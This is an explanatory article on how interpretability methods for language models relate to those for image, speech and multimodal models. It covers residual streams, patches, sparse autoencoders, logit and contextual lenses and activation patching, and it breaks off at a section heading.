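# Interpreting language models and interpreting perception models: how the two problems are related

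## How text models and image models are interpreted

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what neural networks represent and compute. Most of this research now deals with language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, but several of its central ideas came from work on image classifiers. Researchers disagree about how well the methods for text carry over to networks that take in images, video or sound, and about which kind of network they should study first. Text models and image models are now built in very similar ways, but they differ in their inputs and in how much language their training included. Much of the disagreement comes from those differences.

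### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and outputs a new list. The list computed at a given layer and position for a given input is an *activation*, and each entry in it is roughly the output of one *neuron*. Researchers with a copy of the model can record every activation, but they have no key to what the numbers represent.

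Most current models are transformers, whether they handle text or images. A transformer keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position in its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It is a running sum that starts as the vector for the input at that position, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

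In a transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several *attention heads*, and each head scores how much every available position matters to the current one, then copies over a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. The MLP layers process each position separately. In a language model such as GPT-3, a position can draw only on itself and the text before it, while in an image transformer every position can draw on the whole image.

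Most image networks of the 2010s had a different design. Much of the early interpretability work studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. It is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights (five by five, for instance) across the picture, and it has no attention heads or residual stream.

### Tokens and patches

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which come from a fixed, finite list that anyone can inspect. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. Each token has its own learned vector, so the word "cat" enters the network as the same vector every time, apart from an adjustment for its position in the text.

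Images have no such vocabulary, so Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square *patches* and treated them as words. An image 224 pixels on each side, cut into patches 32 pixels on each side, has 7 patches along each edge (224 ÷ 32), or 7 × 7 = 49 in total. Each patch holds 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of the model's working width, which is 768 numbers in the base-size model. The design then adds one more position, the *class token*, which starts with no image content, collects information from the patches through attention, and ends up as the summary of the whole image. The transformer therefore works on 50 positions. Patches of 16 pixels would give 196 positions, or 197 with the class token.

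Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compare these 50 positions with the 1,024 tokens that the language model GPT-2 can take in *Prisma*, a paper that presents an open toolkit for vision interpretability. They also point out that patches have no standard dictionary. An interpreter who finds an attention head copying from the token "Paris" has a hint of what the head is for, but one who finds a head copying from patch 23 has to look at the patch, which may contain parts of unrelated objects, such as an ear and a carpet. The network also has to learn the two-dimensional layout of the patches, because the learned position vectors it receives with them carry no information at the start of training about which patches are neighbours.

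### Five kinds of model, and how much language each one had

A text-only language model, such as GPT-2 or GPT-3, learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text, and it receives no other kind of input.

An image classifier is trained with almost no language. The usual training set is the version of ImageNet with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network receives no sentences, and each category is represented by a position in a list rather than a word. But people drew up that list from things that have names, so the network has to learn distinctions that people already had words for.

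Self-supervised vision models are trained without the categories. The main example is Meta's *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which uses two versions of a network, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same photograph, and the student has to match the teacher's output. In a second task, the student receives an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The training set contains 142 million images without captions, tags or any other text.

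DINOv2 was trained without text, but human categories still entered its training through the choice of images. The team selected them from a pool of 1.2 billion by their similarity to images in existing collections, including a larger version of ImageNet. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) puts the number that resemble ImageNet at roughly 100 million, and *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the whole mix as closely aligned with the classic tests of computer vision. The successor model was also trained without text, and its images raise the same issue. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, assembled a main set of 1,689 million images from about 17 billion Instagram pictures, using automatic clustering to balance it, but batches of pure ImageNet still made up a tenth of the training. Anyone using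 either model to show that a vision model can arrive at human concepts unaided would need a caveat about how its training images were chosen.

Contrastive image-text models are trained directly on language. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images, each paired with text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training processes 32,768 pairs at a time, pushing the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The image encoder never receives a caption as input, but every update to its weights depends on how well its output matches one. The captions contain about as many words as the text used to train GPT-2. Siméoni and colleagues mention two later models of this type, SigLIP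 2 and Perception Encoder, that were trained on more than 40 billion pairs.

The usual *vision-language model* today is a language model with an image encoder attached. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple example, LLaVA. In LLaVA, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into patch vectors, and one learned linear layer converts these into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these *visual tokens* together with the tokens of the user's question. According to *StableLLaVA* (2023), the first stage of training used 595,000 image-text pairs and adjusted only the linear layer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the second stage, which also adjusts at least part of the language model, using a large set of instructions and responses, many of them written by GPT-4. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) lists PaliGemma and Qwen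 as newer models with the same general design.

Language enters LLaVA through the text used to train its language model, through the captions used to train CLIP, and when the designers join the two models. If words describe LLaVA's internals well, that is weaker evidence about perception than the same result in DINOv2 would be.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels and come in families that cover the different orientations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs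 and the fronts of cars. This may happen because the network represents more features than it has neurons, an idea known as *superposition*.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network trained to undo this packing by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Joseph and colleagues, for instance, use a dictionary of 49,152 entries for activations of 768 numbers. The researcher then looks at which inputs switch an entry on and tries to say what those inputs have in common.

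A *lens* is a method for interpreting an activation by comparing it with vectors whose meaning in words is already known. The original lens, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer of a language model and applies the step that normally converts the final layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting ranking of tokens roughly indicates what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

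In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation carries something the output depends on, which a lens alone can't establish. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, also distinguish tools that passively map what a model encodes from tools that intervene.

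A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, for example, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits in language models usually link attention heads and MLP blocks, whereas vision researchers have mostly traced circuits between neurons, channels or features. Two papers that both report a circuit may therefore describe networks at quite different levels of detail.

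### From image classifiers to language models and back

Researchers had already spent years making pictures of what single neurons in image networks respond to. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed going further by studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and weight by weight to work out its algorithms. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. They gave seven arguments for the curve detectors alone. In one, they set the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original. Several others came straight from the methods of visual neuroscience, so the field took its first standards of evidence from the study of vision.

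Work on interpreting language models also had a small start in 2020. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a post from that year by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist for the logit lens. A larger effort began in December 2021, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, again including Olah, observed that nothing comparable to the InceptionV1 project existed for language models and set out to begin one. They did so because language models were spreading quickly and people kept discovering abilities and harmful behaviours in them, sometimes years after training.

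The team found that transformers needed a pretty different approach from InceptionV1, and they began with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They had made much less progress on MLPs, which they called a major weakness of the work. This first transfer of methods, from images to language, was not smooth, so language-model tools may not work on images straight away either.

Researchers never quite stopped interpreting vision models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) traces this work from 2021, when researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to concepts shared between pictures and words. From about 2023, researchers began using newer tools. They first interpreted CLIP's image vectors directly, then trained sparse autoencoders on them. Others extended causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to vision-language models and later to video.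 Recently, some have begun to steer the models that control robots by altering their activations.

Circuit methods were slower to move from language models to vision models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026) describes itself as the first work to trace circuits through a vision-language model. Two months later, *Seeing Through Circuits* stated that methods for recovering circuits as connections between model components had developed exclusively on language models. That claim is slightly overstated, because Joseph and colleagues had already cited automated circuit discovery for vision transformers in 2025 and had connected their toolkit to one such algorithm.

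Still, researchers have more tools for interpreting language models than vision models. For language, the same team lists several, including TransformerLens, which lets researchers record and alter activations, SAELens, which trains sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. For vision, they found no open toolkit of this kind except their own, which covers more than 75 image and video models and includes over 80 trained autoencoders. They attribute vision's slow progress partly to this shortage. They have a toolkit to promote, but later releases support their claim that tools are scarce. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) presents VLM-Lens, a toolkit for vision-language models that supports probing (training a small classifier to test whether activations contain some piece of information) but not yet circuit discovery.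 *DreamReader* (March 2026) still described the toolkits for vision and multimodal models as newer and less unified than those for language, and found no comparable toolkit for diffusion models, which generate images from noise.

The evidence on papers is weaker. Lin and colleagues see a "substantial gap" between what researchers know about language models and about multimodal ones. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that most mechanistic studies concern text-only models, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) makes the same observation about sparse autoencoders. But researchers tend to write such sentences to introduce a paper that fills the gap, and they would probably write them whether the gap was large or moderate.

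A count of papers would be better, but a good one is hard to get. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried keyword searches, one of which returned just 23 publications for 2024. Narrow searches miss papers that don't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and broad ones include work on mechanisms unrelated to neural networks. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) sorted papers by type of data and found that language was the most common and vision second. But that review covers all kinds of explanation methods, and only for models that combine several types of data.

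*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the field by model family and reports that most work concerns convolutional image models, GPT-style text models, and text models like BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. This list includes image networks of InceptionV1's generation but not the vision transformers inside DINOv2 and LLaVA.

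## Four questions that are often run together

On 13 March 2024 Sonia Joseph, the first author of the Prisma paper, announced the toolkit on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), describes interpretability as having strong foundations and a thriving community for language, but lagging behind for other modalities (kinds of data, such as images or sound). Joseph called building up that work crucial for safety, because general AI would handle more than text. Asked in the post whether the two kinds of work differ, Joseph answered "yes and no". Both deal with transformers, so many techniques carry over, but image models have no dictionary of tokens, and each part of an image can attend to every other part.

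One reader objected to calling this crucial. They thought studying several kinds of model was a reasonable hedge, but found the emphasis odd because, in their view, nobody had yet done anything useful with mechanistic interpretability in any domain. They drew a comparison with building fusion power plants. Another reader supported the project because some insights might apply to every kind of model but be easier to find in image models.

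Joseph mostly agreed with the critic, but went further than the post had in replying to the supporter. Interpretability researchers sometimes assume that other modalities are an extension or a subcase of language. Joseph suggested that the other modalities might instead be the more general case, and offered the "loose analogy" that language interpretability may relate to multimodal interpretability as algebra relates to abstract algebra. Joseph's reasons came largely from the philosophy of language, and were described as intuitions that still needed formalising.

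These people were mostly answering different questions, so it helps to give each question a name:

- The *transfer question*: do methods and findings from language models hold for perception models, meaning networks that take in images, sound or other sensor data?
- The *generality question*: is interpreting one kind of model a special case of interpreting the other?
- The *priority question*: which kind of model should researchers study first?
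- The *vocabulary question*: can human words express what a network represents?

Joseph's "yes and no" was about transfer, and the algebra analogy was about generality. The critic and the supporter were arguing about priority. The supporter's suspicion that familiar words mislead people who study language models was about vocabulary.

These questions are easy to confuse. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal*, Joseph promised an essay on why multimodal interpretability differs significantly from language interpretability, and why treating it as a mere extension is a mistake. Those are separate claims, because one field can differ greatly from another and still include it, as abstract algebra includes school algebra. Joseph's own answers in 2024 were that many techniques carry over, that vision may be the more general case, and that newcomers should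 still get a strong foundation in language interpretability first. These answers address different questions and don't contradict one another.

### Whether methods and findings carry over

An interpretability method can work on perception models even when its findings from language models don't hold there. Sparse autoencoders work on image models, but Joseph and colleagues found that effective ones for vision can be much less sparse than those for language, meaning they use more dictionary entries to represent each activation. Whether sparse autoencoders "transfer" therefore depends on whether the question is about the method or its findings.

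The best evidence for transfer would be a tool from language work whose explanations of an image model pass the same causal checks. In a small example from Joseph's 2024 post, patching one attention head in a late layer of an image classifier flipped its prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. This shows that activation patching can find a part of a vision transformer that affects its prediction, but it doesn't show what the head does in general. Joseph listed as an open problem whether the head plays the same role in classifying other images of cats and dogs.

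Evidence against transfer is harder to interpret, because the tool itself may be flawed. *LatentLens* (2026) compares several lenses on the visual tokens of six vision-language models. With the older lenses, including the logit lens, typically 11 to 35 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable. With the paper's new lens, the figure was 86 per cent for one of the same models. A researcher with only the logit lens might have concluded that most visual tokens have no meaning in words, when the problem was largely the lens. One tool's failure is therefore evidence against that tool, and researchers could conclude much about images only if several quite different tools failed.

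A successful result can also be misleading. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to reuse a language model's labelled features for images. The team trained the connection between an image encoder and the language model so that visual tokens would fit the existing dictionary of features. The method worked considerably better with DINOv2 than with CLIP. This is surprising because DINOv2 learned without text, and the team credits DINOv2's more precise handling of location. The method is useful for anyone who wants labels with little effort, but because the team trained the connection to produce the fit, the result is weaker evidence that the image encoder already had the same features on its own.

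### What "more general" means

Joseph didn't define "more general" in the exchange, and we can't test the claim without a definition. One definition that suits the analogy is that problem B is more general than problem A if every method adequate for B is also adequate for A, but not the reverse. The more general problem has fewer adequate methods because a method has to handle more to be adequate for it.

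School algebra deals with unknown numbers, while abstract algebra deals with any collection of objects, including numbers, whose operations obey certain rules. A *group*, for instance, is a collection with one operation that obeys a few such rules. Whatever mathematicians prove about all groups holds for the whole numbers under addition, but some facts about whole numbers aren't true of every group. For whole numbers, a + b always equals b + a. The rotations of a cube also form a group, but turning a cube about one axis and then another can leave it in a different position from making the same turns in the opposite order.

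In algebra, every group theorem is guaranteed to apply to the whole numbers because they obey the group rules. Interpretability has no such list of rules that would make text models a special case, so researchers can only check one method at a time. To do that, they need to settle two further things.

Comparing how general the two problems are requires applying the same standard of "adequate" to both kinds of model. A reasonable standard is that a method's explanations correctly predict how the network behaves on new inputs and after someone alters its activations. The comparison also requires at least one adequate method for B. Otherwise, a problem that no method solves would count as more general than every solvable one, and "more general" would only mean "harder". This matters here because, if the critic was right that mechanistic interpretability had not yet been useful anywhere, a demanding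 standard would leave no adequate method for either kind of model.

For the problem of interpreting perception models to contain the problem of interpreting language models, methods that work on image models would also have to work on text models, while some methods for text models fail on image models. The second condition looks easy to meet. The logit lens, for example, requires a list of words to score. Joseph could use the 1,000 ImageNet categories as a makeshift list for a classifier, but DINOv2 has no such list.

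A single image method that doesn't work on text would refute the first half of the claim. One candidate is the old technique of adjusting an image's pixels little by little until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Tokens can't be adjusted little by little, because no token is halfway between "cat" and "carpet". The supporter in the 2024 thread mentioned another candidate, measuring exactly how far an image autoencoder's output is from the correct one. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so the correct output is known for every picture, but nobody knows the ideal scores for the next word in a sentence.

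A defender of Joseph's view could reply that these are details of technique, and that "find the input that excites this neuron most" is also a method for text. The reply has some merit, but it makes the answer depend on how finely we divide up methods. If the claims are about every method, the claim that perception contains language probably has counterexamples already, and the logit lens is probably a counterexample to the claim that language contains perception. The interesting version of either claim is therefore about most methods, or the most important ones.

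Interpretability methods developed on the image model InceptionV1 were difficult to apply to language models. This is some evidence that methods for images don't automatically work for text, although the change of architecture may explain the difficulty.

The definition does link generality to transfer in one case, because perception could not be strictly more general if every adequate method for language also worked on perception. Joseph makes the much weaker claim that many techniques carry over, which is compatible with any answer to the generality question.

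Combining a language model and an image encoder in one system also doesn't show which of the two interpretation problems is more general. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) joined a language model to an image encoder, kept the weights of both fixed, and trained only a linear layer between them. A method that explained the whole system on every input would have to explain both the original language model and the original image encoder. In that sense, the problem of interpreting the combined system contains both problems.

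Understanding how a language model processes text also does not mean understanding how it processes pictures. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compares how vision-language models do matching tasks on text and on images, and reports that the two circuits use different components. Some of those components do equivalent work, since swapping the ones that process the question and produce the answer did not reduce performance. Swapping the components that process the image or text itself did reduce it.

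### Where to start, and whether words are enough

In mathematics, people worked with numbers for thousands of years before anyone defined the more general idea of a group, and students still learn in that order. So even if language turned out to be strictly a special case of perception, it could still be the right place to begin.

The supporter's case for starting with image models doesn't depend on generality either. Generative image models are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to interpret. This would be a strong reason to start with images if it led to a nearly complete account of one useful image model and the methods then helped with language models, but if the account took years and the lessons applied only to vision, that would be a reason not to. The critic would have much less reason for doubt if interpretability became clearly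 useful for some problem in language models, because work on image models would then no longer take effort away from showing that the approach works at all. The priority question depends mostly on the effort required and the likely benefit, which can change from year to year while the answer to the generality question stays the same.

The vocabulary question does not depend on modality, because it arises even for models that handle only text. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, so that even a language model's notion of "sentiment" is unlikely to match the human one. They propose coining new words. One of their main examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that works on board positions, which are neither text nor sensor data. Other researchers extracted concepts from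 it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words might describe any concept at sufficient length, but they object that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and build with. The claim that existing words are inadequate therefore has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, some features have no adequate description at all. Evidence for this would be a feature that reliably affects the output but that nobody can describe well enough for others to predict when it will be active. In the weak version, an adequate description exists but is too long to be useful. Short descriptions that let people predict a feature's behaviour on new inputs would count against both versions.

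More language in training doesn't seem to guarantee features that people find easier to understand. In 2024 Joseph mentioned an unproven intuition that CLIP would be more interpretable than an ordinary classifier, since captions contain more information than category labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a test that collected more than 15,000 responses from people about where features of six vision transformers respond and what those features represent. Models trained with language and self-supervised models were both less interpretable than classifiers of the same size. However, the classifiers' categories all had names, so language may still have contributed to the result. People may also recognise what a feature responds to without being able to describe it.

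### What differs between language and perception

The usual examples of language and perception differ in at least four ways, not along a single scale. Text comes as discrete tokens, while images are continuous. People invented writing, but not the appearance of natural objects such as trees. Text runs in order, while a picture is laid out in space. Language models learn to predict the next token, while most vision models learn other tasks. Comparing GPT-2 with DINOv2 therefore changes all four factors at once.

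Pixel values are "continuous" only in a loose sense, because computers store them as whole numbers, as they do tokens. But a slightly brighter pixel means almost the same thing, while neighbouring entries in a list of tokens may have nothing in common.

Some less typical cases separate these contrasts:

| Input | Discrete or continuous | Human-made or natural | Ordered or spatial | Training objective of the models studied |
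|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | Discrete | Human-made | Ordered | Next token |
| Photograph of an animal | Continuous | Natural | Spatial | Categories, captions or matching a teacher |
| Photograph of printed text | Continuous | Human-made | Both | Next token, with a separately trained image encoder |
| Picture drawn in text characters | Discrete | Human-made | Spatial, but read in order | Next token |
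| Recorded speech | Continuous | Human-made | Ordered | Transcription, or filling in hidden stretches |
| Genome | Discrete | Natural | Ordered | Next token |

A photograph of a printed page is an image that contains language. Vision-language models use particular attention heads to help read such pages, and researchers disagree about how specialized these heads are. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes them as functionally distinct from the heads that retrieve information from ordinary text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that in two generations of Qwen models they overlap with general heads for retrieving and copying, and that further training mostly changes how much each one matters. Both could be right, since the two sets of heads could overlap without being identical.

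*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) blurs the boundary further. About a tenth of the attention heads in the models studied were responsible for optical character recognition (OCR), or reading text in images, and the same heads could describe parts of images that contain no text. Reading therefore used a general route from images to words. Combining these heads' weights into one matrix revealed information about visual tokens as soon as they entered the language model.

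A picture made of typed characters has visual content in a text format. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to the eyes in a face drawn with keyboard symbols, to eyes in the code for a simple drawing, and to prose about eyes in several languages. An "@" sign alone did not activate the feature; enough of the surrounding face had to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes above the lines that set up the face, the response disappeared. Because the model processes the drawing from beginning to end, rather than all at once as a person sees it, its response to a spatial subject depended on order. The researchers presented these findings as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

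Discrete input doesn't imply discrete representations, either. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the same model decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, but it has to track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 for one and about 45 to 65 for another. Together, the features trace a smooth curve through six dimensions of activation space. When the researchers replaced the activation in those dimensions with the average for another count, the model's line breaking changed. The paper compares these features with curve detectors in vision models, which also divide a continuous quantity into overlapping ranges.

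Recorded speech is continuous and ordered, and it carries both words and nonverbal information. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two speech models: Whisper, which learned from recordings with transcripts, and HuBERT, which learned from sound alone. The features covered meaning and general acoustic properties, as well as laughter, whispering and background noise. More than half reappeared when the team repeated the training from a different random start. Steering features also cut Whisper's false detections of speech by 70 per cent with hardly any increase in transcription errors. The method therefore worked on a continuous signal, but because speech contains language, this is an easier test than images of animals or landscapes would be.

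The genome is a particularly useful case because it differs from prose in only one column of the table. It is a sequence written in four chemical letters, and a model can learn it by predicting the next letter, but no person designed the code. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The model's internal features match the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out, the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that sparse autoencoder features from the same model were more interpretable than its raw activations on 42 of 55 tests.

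So sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in a code that people didn't write. But those tests compare features with what biologists have already annotated, so a feature for something they haven't named would score badly even if it were real. The genome results are therefore better evidence on the transfer question than on the vocabulary question.

Other experiments could isolate the remaining differences. Joseph pointed out that some image models, such as Image GPT, learn by next-token prediction with nearly the same architecture as a language model, so comparing one with an ordinary vision transformer would help show how much the training objective matters. Joseph also suggested restricting a vision transformer's attention to one direction, as in a language model, and checking how information then moves between patches.

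## What happens when language-model tools are applied to images

Lenses and activation patching both rely on properties of text. A lens needs a vocabulary, and activation patching works best on two inputs that differ in a single respect, which are easy to write in words. Images have no vocabulary, and it is hard to make two that differ in only one respect, so researchers have to find substitutes, and their results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

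### The logit lens on text

The logit lens comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2. That model ends with an output embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest version each row holds 1,600 numbers, as many as the residual stream at one position. The lens multiplies this matrix by an earlier layer's activation instead of the last one, which gives a score, called a *logit*, for every token:

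scores = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer and position, and *W* is the output embedding matrix. Each token's score is the inner product of its row of *W* with *h*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

In nostalgebraist's examples, the top-scoring tokens were usually nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers and sensible guesses by the middle ones. After "model with 175", for instance, the lens's top token was "million" in some layers before it became a comma.

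The lens isn't guaranteed to work. A network could do the same computation while rotating its activations at every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the layers in the same coordinates.

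The logit lens also fails on some language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it doesn't give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two text-only models, and suggests that this is due to drift in how features are represented from layer to layer. When the logit lens fails on images, the cause may therefore be unrelated to images.

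The lens is also biased toward the model's predictions. GPT-2's activations mostly resembled the token it was about to predict, not the token it had just received. This is fine for studying what the model will output, but less helpful for learning what an image patch contains, because a patch has no next word.

### Patches read through a list of categories

Joseph replaced the vocabulary with the 1,000 ImageNet categories. An image classifier ends with a matrix that has one row per category, and normally only the class token passes through it. Joseph also passed every patch through it, at every layer, and displayed the top category as an emoji. In a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat patches were labelled as cat and the toilet patches as toilet. The result is a rough segmentation, or map of which object is where, although the network was trained only to give one category per picture.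 The labels also changed with depth. The cat was labelled as a dog going into block 9 of the network and as a cat one block later.

Other readings were odd. The lens labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel" and some children "abaya", a kind of robe. Joseph attributed the "abaya" label partly to having only 1,000 categories to cover everything.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) had already measured how often this works, which a few striking pictures can't show. It used the same formula, with the matrix of categories in place of the matrix of words, and calculated the percentage of patches in the last block for which the picture's correct category ranked first. This was 61 per cent for a base-size model with 32-pixel patches, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Across seven models it ranged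 from 52 to 90 per cent, and the highest score came from a model that had only 100 categories to choose from.

The team then stopped patches from attending to one another, and the figure fell from 61 to 0.12 per cent. A single patch evidently doesn't contain enough information for the network to name the object. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference, so the additional information came from other patches.

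This exchange between patches also explains why the segmentation is only rough. The object's category ranked first in about 72 per cent of the patches showing the object, but also in 56 per cent of the background patches. When the researchers deleted the object's patches from the input, its category still ranked first in 39 per cent of the remaining background patches. The network has learned which surroundings go with which objects. A patch where "cat" ranks first may therefore contain a cat, be next to one, or show the sort of place where cats tend to be.

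Vilas and colleagues also tested whether such readings relate to the network's decisions. They used the category matrix to estimate how far extra attention to each patch would move the class token towards a given category. They could then delete up to 60 per cent of the patches, starting with the least important, without reducing accuracy. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers, called probes, on the activations. The probes were often better at decoding the category from the inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches were important for the network's decisions. The method borrowed from language models predicted this better because it used the network's own output matrix.

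### Visual tokens read as words

A vision-language model has a vocabulary, since most of it is a language model, so researchers can apply the ordinary logit lens to its visual tokens. There is less reason to expect sensible words, though, because the training loss usually covers only the model's predictions in its answer, so the model isn't trained to predict any particular word at the position of an image patch.

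Language-model tools can find words in a model's activations even when the input is an image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) found that in LLaVA 1.5 the activations at visual positions move closer to words that fit the image as they pass through the layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a plate, whose visual tokens are uninformative in the early layers and read as "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

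In the last few layers, the object words can disappear again. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the lens decodes image patches there as commas, articles and prepositions. When the researchers removed a component of the activations associated with text in general, the same patches decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The information about the objects was therefore still in the activations, and at least part of the problem was that the lens shows only the highest-scoring tokens, though the paper treats the result as language distorting the model's visual representations.

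Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA stores information about an object. They replaced chosen visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other images, then checked whether the model could still identify the object. They used 4,318 photographs, each containing a small object that the model named correctly but could no longer name when noise covered it.

Replacing only the tokens at the object's location, about 13 out of 576, removed the object from a third of the model's descriptions. Also replacing the ring of tokens around it, for a total of about 33, raised this to 72 per cent. With direct questions such as "What is on the bed?", the figure was 87 per cent. Replacing similar numbers of random tokens, or tokens picked by a standard importance measure, removed the object less often. So the information stays close to the object but extends into neighbouring positions.

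The researchers also tested the rival idea that the model relies on a few background tokens with unusually large vectors, which seem to store information about the whole image. Replacing these tokens made LLaVA 1.5 fail on at most 5 per cent of descriptions. There were only about three per image, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but they clearly weren't indispensable.

### A lens made from words in context

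The older lenses compare a visual token with isolated words. *LatentLens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a lens of the same name that compares it with words as they appear inside the model partway through a phrase. It works as follows:

1. Run about three million short image descriptions through the language model, and store the activations of their tokens at eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each token per layer.
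2. Run an image through the vision-language model and take the activation of one visual token at any layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between that activation and every stored one, whichever layer it came from. Cosine similarity is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one, so it depends only on direction.
4. Return the five closest matches, each with the phrase it came from.

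One match for a patch showing part of a church tower was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The paper compares this method with the logit lens and with an embedding lens, which uses the vectors words have when they first enter the model.

| Lens | What it compares the activation with | Similarity measure | Interpretable visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Words as they enter the model | Cosine | 32% |
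| Logit lens | Output vectors for words | Inner product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, from eight layers | Cosine | 68% |

The percentages are averages over 15 models and all the layers tested. Two lenses can give different results for the same patch. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the vocabulary has only the words "clock" and "tower", and a patch showing a clock has the activation (4, 1).

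Let the output vector for "clock" be (0, 2) and the one for "tower" be (2, 0). The logit lens gives "clock" a score of 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 and "tower" a score of 4 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 8, so it labels the patch "tower".

LatentLens uses stored activations instead. Suppose the stored activation is (3, 1) for "clock" in "a large stone clock" and (1, 3) for "tower" in "a tall brick tower". The patch's cosine similarity with "clock" is 13 ÷ (√17 × √10), or about 0.997. Its similarity with "tower" is 7 ÷ (√17 × √10), or about 0.54. LatentLens therefore labels the patch "clock".

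The labels differ because "tower" often follows "clock". A language model that has just received "clock" is already computing its next output, "tower", so its activation points mostly towards the output vector for "tower". The choice of similarity measure doesn't matter here, since cosine similarity with the output vectors would also give "tower".

Something very similar happened with a real image of printed words. On one patch LatentLens gave "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato".

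#### How the team tested it

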